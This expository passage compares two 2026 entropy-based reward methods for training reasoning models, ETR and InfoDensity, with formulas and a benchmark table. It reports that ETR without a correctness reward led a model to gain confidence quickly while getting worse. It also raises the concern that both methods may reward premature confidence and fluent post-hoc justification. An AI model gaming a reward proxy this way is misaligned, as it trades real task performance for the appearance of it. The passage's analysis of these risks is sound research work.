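Two methods from 2026 apply their entropy reward only when the answer is correct. *ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a downward trend in token entropy. If H_t is the entropy after step t, the fall at that step is Δ_t = H_{t−1} − H_t. The method keeps a running trend, S_t = 0.9 S_{t−1} + Δ_t, starting from zero, and adds up its values over the trace. In a ten-step trace, a fall at the second step counts about six times as much as an equal fall at the last.

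In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) first checked whether falls in entropy identify good reasoning. A fall at a single step distinguished correct steps from mistakes only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53 across five models. Over whole traces, however, entropy usually ended lower when the reasoning was correct. They therefore base their reward on the full trajectory. They replace the entropy at each step with the highest entropy from that step to the end, and give a larger reward when the average of these values is lower. For example, entropies of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so a late rise also counts against the steps before it. They also reward shorter responses.

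The table shows average accuracy and response length on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| | Before training | ETR | InfoDensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy | 58.1% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tokens | 8,500 | 2,800 | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | 74.0% | 79.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, tokens | 8,900 | 5,100 | 4,200 |

Much of the higher accuracy may come from finishing within the token limit. Wei and colleagues found that their method solved 27.6% of the problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong. On almost all of these, the original model had reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without settling on an answer. Neither study compares its method with training that rewards only correct answers on the same problems, so the effect of the entropy reward is uncertain.

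ETR needed the reward for correct answers. When the distilled model was trained without it, average accuracy fell from 58.1% before training to about 49%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 23.3%. Its responses were very short, so the model had learned to become certain quickly even when this made it worse at solving the problems.

ETR and InfoDensity reward correctness, but they also favour an early fall in uncertainty, whereas Gai and colleagues reward confidence that arrives later. These goals can be compatible, because token entropy can fall while the answer is still undecided. But a model that starts with the right answer and writes a fluent justification for it could also score well under both methods. Making the trained models answer partway through their reasoning would show whether ETR and InfoDensity increase premature confidence.
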